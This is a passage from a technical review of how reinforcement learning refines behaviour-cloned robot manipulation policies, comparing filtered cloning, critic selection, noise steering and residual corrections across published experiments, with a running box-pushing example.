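Here π is the clone before practice, p gives every possible action the same probability, and α sets the scale. The reward is positive for actions that are more likely under π than under p, and negative for those that are less likely. The network is designed to match p in states unlike any in the demonstrations, so the reward there is zero. The robot therefore gets feedback at every step near the demonstrated path and can get more reward by returning to it after drifting away. DAgger also trains the robot in states that result from its own mistakes, but it needs a person to label them.

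In the box example, suppose the clone gives the top grip a probability of 0.9, the side grip almost 0.1 and the push 0.001. With α = 1, the rewards are about +1.0, −1.2 and −5.8. The push gets by far the worst reward, although it always works. The formula treats the clone's preferences as correct, so the learned reward includes the demonstrators' bias against pushing.

The formula is useful because the clone is already a good policy for its own reward. Scherer and colleagues train the critic on the demonstrations and the learned reward before practice begins, which largely avoids the early loss of skill that an untrained critic can cause.

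They applied the method to π0.5 on six simulated tasks. That model stayed frozen and predicted ten actions at a time. A smaller network, first trained by behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations, predicted a new action at every step, and the robot executed the average of the two predictions. RL updated only the smaller network.

After practice, the robot succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on five of the six tasks. Threading improved most, from 14 to 92 per cent. The original clone approached the hole along widely varying paths, and practice taught the robot to line up properly before inserting. The method did not significantly improve nut assembly, but every other method in the comparison lowered the success rate on that task. The residual method of Ankile and colleagues, trained with a task reward, matched this learned-reward method on three tasks and did better on another.

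Practice usually helped more than extra demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations improved the clone on most tasks, but clearly beat practice only on nut assembly. In a physical test, an arm with a rounded tip had to push a cube along a track without letting it slide off the side. After about 28 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded nearly every time. A clone that received the same amount of extra human data instead of practice succeeded about half the time.

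The simulated tests did use a little information about the task, because the simulator ended an episode when the robot succeeded. If every demonstrated action earned a positive reward, finishing would stop those rewards, so the robot might learn to delay. Scherer and colleagues describe preventing this by shifting the reward so that it is always negative. Finishing then spares the robot further penalties, so the success signal affects learning even though success earns no bonus.

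Practice in this form mainly corrects the clone where it departs from the demonstrations. Scherer and colleagues warn that it can also reinforce the demonstrators' faults, such as hesitation. A robot trained this way to move the box would become better at gripping it and even less likely to push it.

### Whether any of this is a new strategy

Most gains on familiar tasks are in reliability. Larger datasets, voting, demonstrated recoveries and learned rewards all help a robot carry out demonstrated behaviour with fewer mistakes. Work in new kitchens, on new robots or with new combinations of cubes and plates extends known skills to new situations.

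Imitation comes closest to producing a new strategy when it recombines demonstrated skills. Suppose the training data show people gripping boxes and pushing books across a table. If someone tells the robot to push the box, a policy that combines skills well might do it immediately, even though nobody demonstrated it. If the instruction is only to move the box to the marked spot, a faithful clone will still grip it, because people gripped boxes when they received that instruction. The idea of pushing has to come from whoever writes the instruction, and cloning provides no way to discover that pushing works better.

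A language model could suggest pushing, receive the result and suggest it again if it worked. The combined system would then explore, but only through the language model, and the cloned policy would still need to be able to push. The LEGO test shows how much can go wrong when a model has a good plan but can't make the movements it requires.

π0.7 is harder to classify. Some of the earlier policies whose attempts it learned from had themselves been trained with RL. If it uses a strategy that no human operator demonstrated, an earlier policy may have discovered that strategy with the help of a reward.

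## Learning from the robot's own successes

When a robot practises a task, someone can label each attempt a success or a failure. Several popular methods use these labels as a reward to choose which of the cloned policy's behaviours the robot should use more often, while leaving the range of behaviours much as it was.

### Cloning the successes

Filtered cloning retrains a behaviour-cloned policy on its own successful attempts. It still uses the ordinary cloning loss, so the reward affects training only by determining which recordings are used.

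In the box example, an episode is a single choice, so the value Q(a) of an action is simply its success rate. If the clone takes action a with probability π(a) and succeeds at an overall rate J, the share of action a among the successes is

π_new(a) = π(a) · Q(a) / J

The clone uses the top grip in 90 per cent of attempts and succeeds in half of those, so successful top grips make up 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of all attempts. Successful side grips make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which brings the total success rate to 0.51. After retraining on these successes, the clone grips from the side in 0.06/0.51 = 11.8 per cent of attempts instead of 10, and its success rate rises from 51 to 51.2 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of a side grip against a top grip by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the success rate reaches about 54 per cent after 10 rounds, 58 after 20 and 59.6 after 30. The push would succeed every time,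 but the clone never tries it, so retraining never introduces it.

Progress is slow because a single success is weak evidence that the action was a good one. Half of all top grips succeed, and the filter keeps all of those successes. The gain from one exact round equals the variance of the success rates among the clone's own actions, divided by J, so filtered cloning gains nothing if all the actions work equally well. Here the gain is 0.0009/0.51, or less than 0.2 percentage points.

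Discarding failed demonstrations before any practice is one round of the same procedure, because it already uses a sparse reward to select the training data. Keeping only the box demonstrators' successes produces the clone with 11.8 per cent side grips.

Suppose the clone gave the push a probability of 0.0001 instead of zero. With unlimited attempts, the push would become the most common action after 14 rounds. But 1,000 real attempts have a 90 per cent chance of containing no push, in which case a clone that matched the successful attempts exactly would give the push a probability of zero.

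### Many rounds of filtered cloning

Repeatedly cloning a policy's own successes can make it worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, started with a VLA cloned from one demonstration of each LIBERO-Spatial task. After six rounds, its average success rate had fallen from 59 to 46 per cent. One further run ended at 1.2 per cent. The robot had practised at a sampling temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more common. Cloning those attempts at the normal temperature teaches the policy to act that randomly all the time, which may explain part of the decline.

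Wang and colleagues prevented most of the damage by checking each new policy before adopting it. After each round, they compared the new policy with the old one on 200 fresh episodes and kept the new one only if it did at least as well. With this check, the success rate after six rounds was 58 per cent, which was no improvement on the original policy.

Gated training worked better with GRPO, which compares successes with failures from the same starting scene. Over twelve rounds, success on new object placements rose by 3.5 points on one set of tasks and 7.4 on another. When the original policy generated all the practice data, success fell, and the final policies were 7 to 9 points worse. The original policy's attempts probably contain little information about the mistakes an updated policy makes.

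Filtered cloning made little difference in a task with a chess king. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a VLA to move the king between named squares in simulation, then added the robot's own attempts to an equal number of demonstrations. Filtered cloning was about three points ahead of plain cloning at two intermediate training lengths, but not at the longest.

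Kripner and Straka also tried to use the failures. A learned value function labelled each moment of practice as better or worse than expected, and the policy learned to act according to the label. At test time, they gave it the "better" label. It succeeded 30 per cent of the time with that label and 24 per cent with the other, so it had learned the distinction, but it did no better than plain cloning. They observed that their trained policies moved with less variety than the demonstrator, so the robot's attempts may have contained few better alternatives to learn from.

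Filtering also requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified successful attempts well enough for a robot to keep improving. Training on unfiltered attempts brought only marginal gains in one set of tests, but a Panda arm still improved in every round. The system learns to predict how a scene will change, and failed attempts are useful for that too.

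### Scoring actions before executing them

Best-of-N selection uses the reward when the robot chooses an action: the clone proposes N actions and a critic picks one. With N = 32, at least one proposal in the box example is a side grip 97 per cent of the time. With a perfect critic, the robot would succeed in 59.7 per cent of attempts with no retraining of the clone, a rate that filtered cloning needs about 30 rounds to reach. The difficulty is in training the critic, which has to learn that one grip works 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent.

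A critic can learn from a failed attempt that its actions led to a return of zero, whereas a clone that copied the attempt would learn to fail. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues used this difference in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) to build a method called Q-Planning. They froze a cloned policy with several billion parameters and trained a separate critic with about one billion, first on the demonstrations and then on every practice attempt. They gave failed attempts a reward of zero at every step.

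On a physical two-armed robot, they recorded 100 demonstrations of each of two tasks, and the robot then made 100 practice attempts at each. Success rates were:

| Task | Clone alone | Clone with critic, before practice | Clone with critic, after practice | Filtered cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack plastic cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Slot a card into a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

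Only the critic changed during practice, so the improvements from 65 to 90 per cent and from 40 to 80 per cent must come from its better scoring of the cloned policy's proposals.

The first jump, before practice, is harder to interpret. Q-Planning executes a weighted average of the proposed chunks, with weights proportional to exp(Q/λ). The Q values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 1, so the best proposal gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. The robot's movement is therefore close to a plain average of the proposals, and some of the early gain may come from the averaging itself, which is safe only when the proposals are similar.

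On ten long LIBERO tasks, Q-Planning's success rate rose from 93 to 99 per cent over ten rounds of practice. Executing the single best proposal reached 95 per cent, and filtered cloning reached 93.5 per cent. Each figure comes from 200 test episodes, so the gap between 95 and 99 per cent is eight episodes.

### Steering the clone's noise

In a given state, the noise z determines which action a flow or diffusion clone takes. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this to control a frozen clone. In its method, DSRL, a small RL policy takes the state as input and outputs z, the clone converts z into an action, and the robot executes it. For the RL policy, z is the action and the clone is part of the environment.

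Suppose z in the box example is a single number, and the clone grips from the side whenever z is above 1.28, which happens in 10 per cent of random draws. An RL policy that learns to pick z = 1.5 gets a side grip every time, but it cannot get a push if no value of z leads to one.

DSRL needs no access to the clone's weights, but it must keep z within a limited range because extreme noise was very rare in the clone's training and may make it behave unpredictably. For the VLA π0 in simulation, the noise for one chunk consists of 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues had the RL policy output only 32 numbers and repeated them for every step, which was still enough to control the robot.

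Their method can also learn about noise it has never tried. It uses one critic to score actions and a second to score values of the noise, z. The second critic learns by passing random values of z through the clone and copying the first critic's scores for the resulting actions. If many values of z lead to the same grip, trying that grip once gives information about all of them. In a simulated test, this halved the practice the robot needed.

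Starting from a clone trained on ten demonstrations, a physical arm improved from 2 successes in 10 trials to 9 in 10 after about 40 episodes of practice. A standard RL method with the same demonstrations that did not start from the clone never succeeded, even when a person stepped in to correct it. Steering π0 raised its success at switching on a toaster from 5 in 20 trials to 18 in 20 after 80 episodes.

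Steering can be combined with the other two methods. *OGPO* describes a variant that chooses the best of several steered actions and trains the steering policy to imitate successful attempts.

### Why reweighting cannot add an action

Filtered cloning and best-of-N selection both change the clone's action probabilities by multiplying them:

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) · w(s, a) / Σ π(a′|s) · w(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

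In exact filtered cloning, the weight w is the chance of success after taking the action. In best-of-N selection, w depends on how the action's value ranks among the clone's other options, and it can never exceed N. An action with π(a|s) = 0 stays at zero probability regardless of its weight, the number of rounds or the accuracy of the critic. DSRL, by contrast, can make an extremely rare action routine if it finds the right z, but it too can only produce actions that the clone generates from some z. Giridhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Q-Planning, saying that tasks on which the clone never produces a successful chunk "remain out of reach".

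Retraining a network on the robot's successes can slightly change its behaviour in states that those successes do not contain, and averaging proposed actions can produce one that lies between them. Neither effect directs the robot towards untried strategies.

Kowshik and colleagues tested how much the limit matters when the clone is weak. They trained the VLA π0.5 on a single demonstration of each of ten long LIBERO tasks, then let it practise using either DSRL or filtered cloning. The clone succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time on average. DSRL left that average unchanged, and filtered cloning raised it to 39 per cent. On one task, filtered cloning raised the success rate from 34 to 68 per cent. Neither method helped on another task, where the clone succeeded only 4 per cent of the time.

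They then sampled 33 actions from each policy at one decisive moment in an episode. The actions from DSRL and filtered cloning stayed close to the original clone's samples and led to failure. MiDAS, which can make larger corrections, chose an action far from those samples and succeeded. This is only one state, but the result matches the averages. The clone was heading for the right objects but failing at the precise movements, and selecting among its own actions could not fix that.

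The same restriction makes these methods attractive on real hardware. The robot keeps to movements that resemble demonstrated ones, so early practice is less likely to break something or undo what the clone already does well. The search is also much smaller than one over all possible joint movements, which is why 40 to 100 episodes can be enough. Widening the clone's range of actions first, as posterior behavioural cloning does, provides more behaviours for the reward to reinforce. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that even a clone trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations could be steered to solve a can-moving task, as long as it sometimes succeeded. They know of no way to predict how far a particular clone can improve.

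### Small corrections to a frozen clone

Sun and Song describe RL as "distribution contraction". In their view, a good clone already proposes workable actions among poor ones, and the job of RL is to concentrate its behaviour on the workable ones. Their method, DICE-RL, combines best-of-N selection with a residual policy that corrects each proposed chunk. It trains the correction to maximise

Q(s, a_base + a_residual) − β · ‖a_residual‖²

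where ‖a_residual‖² is the sum of the squared corrections and β sets the strength of the penalty. A correction ten times as large costs a hundred times as much, so the robot normally stays close to the clone.

A constant penalty would also suppress useful corrections. DICE-RL therefore drops the penalty when the critic's value estimate for the corrected action is at least as high as its estimate for the original, but still below the return the robot has actually achieved from that state. The second condition guards against a critic that overestimates actions it has little data on. In tests, dropping the penalty under these conditions helped most on the two longest tasks.

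Tool Hang, robomimic's wrench-hanging task, was the hardest of these. A clone trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 45 per cent of the time. After about 2,000 practice episodes, DICE-RL exceeded 90 per cent, both from exact object positions and from camera images. Two other methods that learn corrections did well on easier tasks but collapsed on the long ones. DSRL kept the clone's initial skill but learned more slowly.

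To see how the policy had changed, Sun and Song also sampled many actions in states from the demonstrations and measured changes in their estimated value and entropy, a measure of how spread out the actions are. The states with the largest gains in value also had the largest drops in entropy. The policy became much more consistent just before and during insertion, where precision matters, and changed less while the arm moved through free space.

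When two episodes started from slightly different states, their paths stayed closer together under the fine-tuned policy than under the clone, and the distance between them was steadier. The fine-tuned policy was also more robust to random disturbances that the researchers added to its actions, but they do not claim that it handles unfamiliar situations better.

Sun and Song found that clones from the middle of training improved most. They estimated how often a clone proposes an action about as good as the demonstrator's, and how varied its poor proposals are. Further cloning made poor proposals less varied, and so easier to correct, but it also made good proposals rarer. Clones from the middle of training had the best balance of the two. In one two-armed task, a clone of operators with mixed skill started with a higher success rate than a clone of skilled operators but ended with a lower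 one, probably because its mistakes were more varied.

It is less clear that early stopping helps other methods. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a clone for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 passes through the data and found almost no difference in how well DSRL could steer it. They used only the can-moving task, one of the easier ones in robomimic.

DICE-RL also worked on three physical tasks: inserting a gear with a tolerance of about a millimetre, screwing in a light bulb, and threading a rubber belt around two pulleys. A person watched each attempt, marked it a success or failure, and reset the scene. The cloned policy had tended to let the belt slip off the first pulley or release it too early, and the largest gains in value came at those moments.

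"Contraction" explains only part of DICE-RL's success. In the one-demonstration tests by Kowshik and colleagues, it reached a success rate of 89.3 per cent, about 50 points above filtered cloning and 56 above DSRL. Residual corrections are the main feature those two methods lack, so much of the gain probably came from actions the clone could not readily produce. Learning these corrections still requires some successes. In a simulated kitchen task, where the robot had to put a cup and a bowl in a dishwasher and close it, the clone never succeeded, and neither did DICE-RL or any other method in the comparison.

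DICE-RL would still not discover the push in the box example, because the penalty discourages such a large correction and the critic has no data from a successful push that would justify lifting the penalty.

### Losing alternative strategies

A policy that concentrates on what works can lose other strategies that also work. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured this loss in simulated tasks with several known solutions. They fine-tuned behaviour-cloned diffusion policies with a residual policy, with DSRL, or by updating the cloned policy's own weights. The table gives the overall success rate, followed by the average number of strategies that still worked at least 80 per cent of the time.

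| Task | Clone | Residual policy | DSRL | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one of 2 goals | 32%, 0 | 100%, 2 | 98%, 2 | 93%, 2 |
| Lift an object with one of 2 grasps | 14%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 78%, 0.7 | 99%, 1 |
| Pass obstacles by one of 24 routes | 94%, 20 | 98%, 1 | 100%, 2 | 100%, 6.3 |
| Do 3 kitchen chores in one of 24 orders | 0%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 99%, 1 | 56%, 0.7 |

In the obstacle task, fine-tuning raised the success rate by at most six points and eliminated most of the 20 routes that already worked. A test that measured only success would have shown the improvement but not the lost routes. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the policy lost them because shorter routes earned more reward.

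Filtered cloning can lose a strategy even if it is as good as the others. Suppose two grips always work, a clone uses each half the time, and every round retrains it on 50 new successes alone. If one round happens to contain 28 of one grip and 22 of the other, the next clone starts from those proportions. The imbalance drifts at random until one grip vanishes, which takes about 70 rounds on average, and reweighting cannot bring it back.

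Some narrowing of the robot's behaviour is harmless or even necessary, since there may be only one good way to seat a gear on a rod. But a robot that has learned only one route past the obstacles has no alternative if something blocks that route, and if the task changes, later practice starts from less varied behaviour.

Longhini and colleagues reduced the loss with an extra reward for distinct behaviour. They give the steering policy a code number at the start of each episode and train a second network to predict the code from the states the robot visits. The robot gets more reward when the prediction is right, so different codes produce recognisably different movements. The policy learns these codes before they add the task reward, because otherwise the robot might settle on one solution before it had separated the others.

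With this reward, the residual policy kept both grasps in the lifting task and still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. In the obstacle task, the policies kept 7 to 10 of the 24 routes, depending on the fine-tuning method. In the kitchen task, DSRL kept an average of 2.3 orders instead of one, but its overall success rate fell from 99 to 82 per cent.

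## Reaching behaviour that nobody demonstrated

A robot that has only gripped a box needs a source of other actions before it can learn to push the box. These actions can come from random noise, a second network, a person who takes over the controls, an unusual starting position, or a very large number of attempts in a simulator. The reward then has to make pushing more common before imitation of the demonstrations removes it.

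Behaviour can be new in quite different ways:

| Change | In the box example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Local correction | The fingers close a centimetre further to the right | The grip and the order of movements |
| Faster version | The hand grips without the operator's pause | The path of the hand and the box |
| Different strategy | The hand pushes the box | Only the goal |

A discount factor below 1 directly favours faster versions, whereas a different strategy earns nothing until the robot has tried it and succeeded.

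### Switching imitation off state by state

DAPG, the method from the Adroit experiments, lowers the weight of imitation everywhere at the same rate. In 2017, Nair and colleagues made the decision separately for each demonstrated state, with a rule they called a Q-filter. For a demonstrated pair (s, a), the imitation loss is

‖π(s) − a‖² if Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)), and 0 otherwise

where π(s) is the single action that the policy currently chooses. Training pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's action only if the critic gives that action the higher value. Suppose the policy has begun to push the box, and the critic has learned that a push is worth 1.0 and a top grip 0.5. The recorded top grips then no longer affect the policy in that state. Nair and colleagues report that their policies often ended up outperforming the demonstrator.

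The filter can only protect a discovery once it has been made, so the new actions in those experiments had to come from random noise. The filter also relies on a critic that may have had no pushes in its training data and so may estimate their value wrongly. DICE-RL's rule for dropping its penalty on corrections includes a safeguard against such errors.

### How far corrections reach

Residual policies create new actions by adding a learned correction to the clone's actions. Ankile and colleagues trained one entirely on a physical wheeled humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom and two five-fingered hands, which had to pass a package from one hand to the other. The reward signalled only success. They describe this as the first successful real-world RL training on a humanoid with dexterous hands. Before the residual policy began learning, the robot collected attempts with uniform random noise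 added to the clone's commands, which gave the critic some alternatives to compare. The clone planned actions in chunks, but the residual policy corrected every step, so the robot could respond to a slipping package without waiting for the next chunk.

How far small corrections can move a robot's hand depends on whether each command specifies a movement relative to the current position or a target position. Ankile and colleagues used simulated robots of both kinds. If a residual policy can change each relative movement by 2 millimetres, it can lower the hand by 5 centimetres in 25 steps, which might be enough to turn a top grip into a push. If the commands are targets, the same limit keeps each target within 2 millimetres of the clone's. Even with relative commands, the clone may steer the hand back towards its usual path, and the residual policy would have to overcome that at every step.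 It would also get no reward for the first 24 steps unless the whole sequence led to success.

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) corrects whole chunks from the VLA π0.5. The VLA proposes several chunks, and a smaller "edit policy" changes each number in them by at most β. A critic scores the original and edited chunks, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. The VLA also keeps training with its ordinary cloning loss during practice, so its proposals can shift, and later edits start from the shifted proposals. The total change can therefore exceed the limit on a single edit.

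The method succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on each of eight physical tasks, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data per task. The clones had averaged 20.5 out of 30. On four of the tasks, Dong and colleagues also compared it with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when necessary, and with DSRL, which steers a frozen clone's noise:

| Task (successes in 30 trials) | Clone | HG-DAgger | DSRL | EXPO-FT |
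|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg | 16 | 18 | 15 | 30 |
| Pick up a cube | 22 | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| Pocket a pool ball | 23 | 14 | 25 | 30 |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 | 24 | 12 | 30 |

Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 90 per cent. The 19 minutes cover only the robot's movements during practice, not the demonstrations or resetting the scene. Dong and colleagues made sure that each clone succeeded at least about 40 per cent of the time before RL began. The tasks needed better aim, timing and force, all of which a bounded edit can supply. The results are strong evidence that RL can make a known strategy reliable very quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find another.

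*RFS*, a method for dexterous hands, learns a correction and the clone's starting noise together. In the box example, the noise could select the side grip and the correction could straighten it. Both would improve demonstrated behaviour, but the push, which nobody demonstrated, would still have to come from the correction.

### Choosing between a clone and an RL policy

A robot can also have two complete policies, one behaviour-cloned and one trained separately with RL, and choose between the actions they propose. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, Imitation Bootstrapped RL (IBRL), in which the robot executes whichever action a critic gives the higher estimated value. The critic starts with random values, so its early estimates are unreliable, and IBRL relies on stored demonstrations to train it.

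Dodeja and colleagues try to give the critic a better start by extracting values from the clone. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that demonstrators choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so better actions are more common. Taking logarithms and averaging over the clone's actions then gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) + α H(s)

V(s) is the average return from state s, estimated by running the clone for a few episodes. H(s) is the entropy of the clone's action probabilities. An action gets a high value if the clone often takes it in a state from which the clone usually succeeds.

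The box demonstrators violate this assumption because they prefer the worse grip. Suppose their clone assigns a probability of 0.9 to the top grip, 0.099 to the side grip and 0.001 to the push. With α = 1, the setting Dodeja and colleagues use, the formula gives values of about 0.74, −1.47 and −6.07. The true success rates are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the formula ranks the three actions in reverse order.

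Practice can correct part of this. Q2RL judges the clone's actions with a frozen copy of the extracted values. It judges the RL policy's actions with a second copy, which it trains on real rewards. If the RL policy tries pushing often enough, the estimated value of pushing rises towards 1.0, and the robot pushes once that estimate exceeds the frozen 0.74 for the top grip. A side grip would be a more modest improvement and reach only 0.6, so the robot would keep using the overrated top grip whenever the clone proposed it.

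In principle, this gives the method more reach than a residual policy, because the RL policy can choose any action, however far it is from the clone's. Dodeja and colleagues make this argument and add that residual methods require tuning the size of the corrections for each task. But the RL policy still has to find the push through its own random variation. They also add an imitation term to its training to keep the physical robot's movements safe and smooth, and note that this can sometimes prevent perfect success.

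On real robots, Q2RL learned tasks such as pipe assembly in one to two hours of practice. Its success rates were as high as 100 per cent and up to 3.75 times the clone's. In most simulated tests, success rose from 50–60 per cent to 80–100 per cent.

### What a person can add during practice

People supplied some of the actions in the EXPO-FT experiments. An operator watched the robot and could take over with a hand controller in the middle of a chunk. The computer stored the person's commands in place of the robot's and trained on the resulting episode, including its reward. Operators intervened often at first and had stopped by the end of training.

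An operator who intervenes during RL can introduce any action they think of and can perform through the controller. If the operator pushes the box once and it lands on the spot, the critic can be trained on a successful push, and RL can build on it. HG-DAgger would copy the push too, but without a reward it could not learn that the push was better than the grips. Learning without a reward can matter a lot, as in the pool task, where training on human corrections alone reduced success from 23 in 30 to 14 in 30, perhaps because people cannot correct a fast stroke precisely enough.

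Interventions alone do not replace a good starting policy either. Dong and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL, which trains a small policy from scratch with RL and human help. With the standard amount of practice, it never picked up the cube in 30 trials. With more practice, it picked up the cube 27 times but pocketed the pool ball only 13 times.

If a person supplies the first push, though, somebody has demonstrated it, and the robot has been spared the hardest part of exploration.

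### One demonstration and six hours of practice

Kowshik and colleagues tested how much a robot can learn on its own from a very weak start. Without any demonstration, π0.5 failed every attempt at their simulated tasks. A clone of one demonstration per task usually headed for the right objects but moved too imprecisely. Their method, MiDAS, then works as follows:

1. The frozen clone makes about 200 full-length attempts. A small network learns to reproduce the clone's proposals, and a critic learns from the outcomes.
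2. During practice, the small network receives the clone's chunk and outputs a complete replacement. In simulation, no fixed limit keeps the replacement close to the original.
3. For each stored state, the program samples 16 replacement chunks and adds the clone's own. It keeps the eight that the critic rates highest and adjusts each one in the direction that increases its estimated value.
4. The small network learns to output the best result.
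5. A separate store of successful episodes supplies a fifth of every training batch, so that failures do not swamp the few successes.

The table compares success rates on ten long LIBERO tasks, on the one of those ten where the cloned policy performed worst, and on three kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, another simulator.

| Method | LIBERO average | Weakest LIBERO task | RoboCasa average |
|---|---|---|---|
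| Clone of one demonstration | 33.5% | 4.0% | 22.2% |
| DSRL (steering) | 33.5% | 3.3% | 19.1% |
| Filtered cloning | 39.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| DICE-RL | 89.3% | 92.0% | 69.3% |
| MiDAS | 91.2% | 82.7% | 89.3% |

The weakest task was putting a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, and only the two methods that can correct the clone's actions improved on it. MiDAS's lead on RoboCasa comes mainly from one long task with a coffee machine, where DICE-RL averaged 19 per cent. Kowshik and colleagues suspect that DICE-RL did worse there because it has no separate store for new successes.

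Practice also improved performance more than a few extra demonstrations did. One demonstration per LIBERO task with MiDAS gave a success rate of 91.2 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for cloning five demonstrations per task. The single demonstration was still necessary, because without it the same training procedure stayed at zero throughout. Good visual features also mattered. On the tasks used to test this, training failed when the small network had to learn to interpret the images from scratch.

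In another test, Kowshik and colleagues permanently penalised the robot for departing from successful recorded behaviour, and its performance fell. As with the Q-filter, the robot did better once imitation no longer constrained it.

The clones were less weak on a physical robot with two arms. The robot practised each of two tasks for five to six hours, or 350 attempts, and this time a limit kept each joint within 0.2 radians of the clone's proposal. Success rose from 40 to 67 per cent at sorting two blocks into containers, and from 27 to 80 per cent at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the improvement in block sorting could be due to chance. In that task the researchers also saw corrective movements that the clone had never made. The limit leaves room for such movements, because turning a joint 0.2 radians shifts a gripper half a metre away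 by about 10 centimetres.

### What wider starting states could not fix

The policies trained with MiDAS were reliable only near situations they had practised in. They performed about as well as before with new colours and rephrased instructions, but swapping the positions of two objects reduced average success on five tasks from 88.7 per cent to zero. Replacing a book with a quite different object reduced success from 98.7 to 2 per cent. A new bowl that the robot could grasp in the same way as the old one had little effect on success.

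Kowshik and colleagues then widened the range of starting states in stages. Objects started up to 5 centimetres from their usual positions, then up to 10, then up to 20, and the robot moved to the next stage once it succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. On the two tasks where they tried this, success with 10-centimetre shifts rose from 18 to 52 per cent, without any new demonstrations. A policy cloned from 50 human demonstrations reached 72 per cent.

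The variety in the data probably caused the gap. A policy cloned from 50 successful attempts by the MiDAS policy handled shifted objects worse than the MiDAS policy itself. The human demonstrations covered a much broader range of states.

The staged approach works because each shift requires only a slight change to a movement the robot can already make. Kowshik and colleagues write that widening the starting states "cannot recover behaviors that lie outside the support of the initial policy". They also find that MiDAS reaches actions outside the clone's effective support. The two findings are compatible because a robot can make a movement that the clone almost never makes while still following the clone's plan of grasping one can after the other. The corrections supply missing movements within a plan, but swapped objects may require a different order or direction of approach.

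The experiment varied only the positions of the objects. Starting the hand in an unusual place would be a more direct way to discover pushing. If some episodes began with the hand low on the table behind the box, almost any forward movement would push it. The robot would then have to learn to reach that position from its ordinary start, as in the backwards practice on the combination lock. Someone would still have to choose the starting position or write a program that searches for useful ones.

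### A simulated robot that learned to push

The clearest report of a new strategy comes from simulation and closely resembles the box example. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot picked up the can, carried it over and put it down. After RL, it pushed the can into place without gripping it. The same change appeared in tasks that required placing one object beside another. They call this "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut.

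Their policy is a VLA that outputs actions as tokens, and they trained it with GRPO, which compares eight attempts from the same starting scene. The reward was sparse, so a successful push earned as much as a successful grip. Three changes encouraged exploration:

- They discarded groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed.
- They sampled actions at a temperature of 1.6. If there are only two options, this raises the probability of the rarer one from 0.001 to 0.013.
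- The algorithm usually stops reinforcing an action within an update once its probability has grown by 20 per cent. They raised this limit to 28 per cent.

Each change improved success on the long LIBERO tasks by 10 to 15 points. Training also omitted the usual penalty for departing from the original policy.

Nobody programmed the robot to push, so the first successful push must have come from random variation, likely a failed grip. The clone succeeded at the can task only 28 per cent of the time, and a gripper that misses a can may knock it towards the pot. RL rewards such accidents, which makes them more likely. If pushing then succeeds more often than gripping, further training favours it.

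A simulator can run enough attempts for such accidents to happen. Each update used 64 scenes with eight attempts at each, so 300 updates involve more than 150,000 attempts. An accident that happens once in 10,000 attempts would occur about 15 times. Kowshik and colleagues' physical robot made 350 attempts at each task, so the same accident would have about a 3 per cent chance of happening even once.

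Policies learned in simulation do not always work on physical robots. Li and colleagues trained policies for four tasks entirely in simulation and tested them on physical arms, with 50 trials per task. Average success was 17.5 per cent for the clones and 38.5 per cent after RL. In the bottle-pickup task, the clone never succeeded on the physical robot, while the RL-trained policy succeeded in 14 per cent of trials. RL on the physical robot would probably have had no successes to learn from at first, whereas RL in simulation had some.

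These tests show that simulated practice can improve real performance, but the reported pushes all took place in simulation. A real push depends on friction, and a tall can may tip over. Such details can matter a lot. The simulated pen-spinning policies failed every trial on physical hands until the researchers refined them.

### Starting at or near zero

RL did nothing for a policy that never succeeded. *The first version of the paper,* *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), compares three starting points on five simulated tasks:

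| Demonstrations per task | Average success before RL | After RL | Picking up two bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% | 1.2% → 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

The VLA without demonstrations had already learned from a large collection of robot data, but it did not succeed once. Li and colleagues conclude that RL brings negligible improvement if the starting success rate is below about 5 per cent.

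That threshold is not general, since MiDAS raised its success rate from 4 to 82.7 per cent. GRPO learns nothing from groups without a success, and at a success rate of 1.2 per cent, only about 9 per cent of groups of eight contain one. MiDAS stores every success, trains on it repeatedly, and has a critic that can also learn from failures. Its tasks may also have been easier to improve on, because the scenes varied less. A low success rate can therefore be enough for a method that reuses its data well, but neither method made any progress from zero.

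A starting policy's success rate is an incomplete measure of its value for RL. On the can task, RL raised the success rate of the clone trained on 100 demonstrations from 9.4 to 51.6 per cent, a larger gain than the stronger clone's rise from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent. If accidental pushes helped, the clumsier clone may have been nearly as good a starting point.

### Sharpening or discovery

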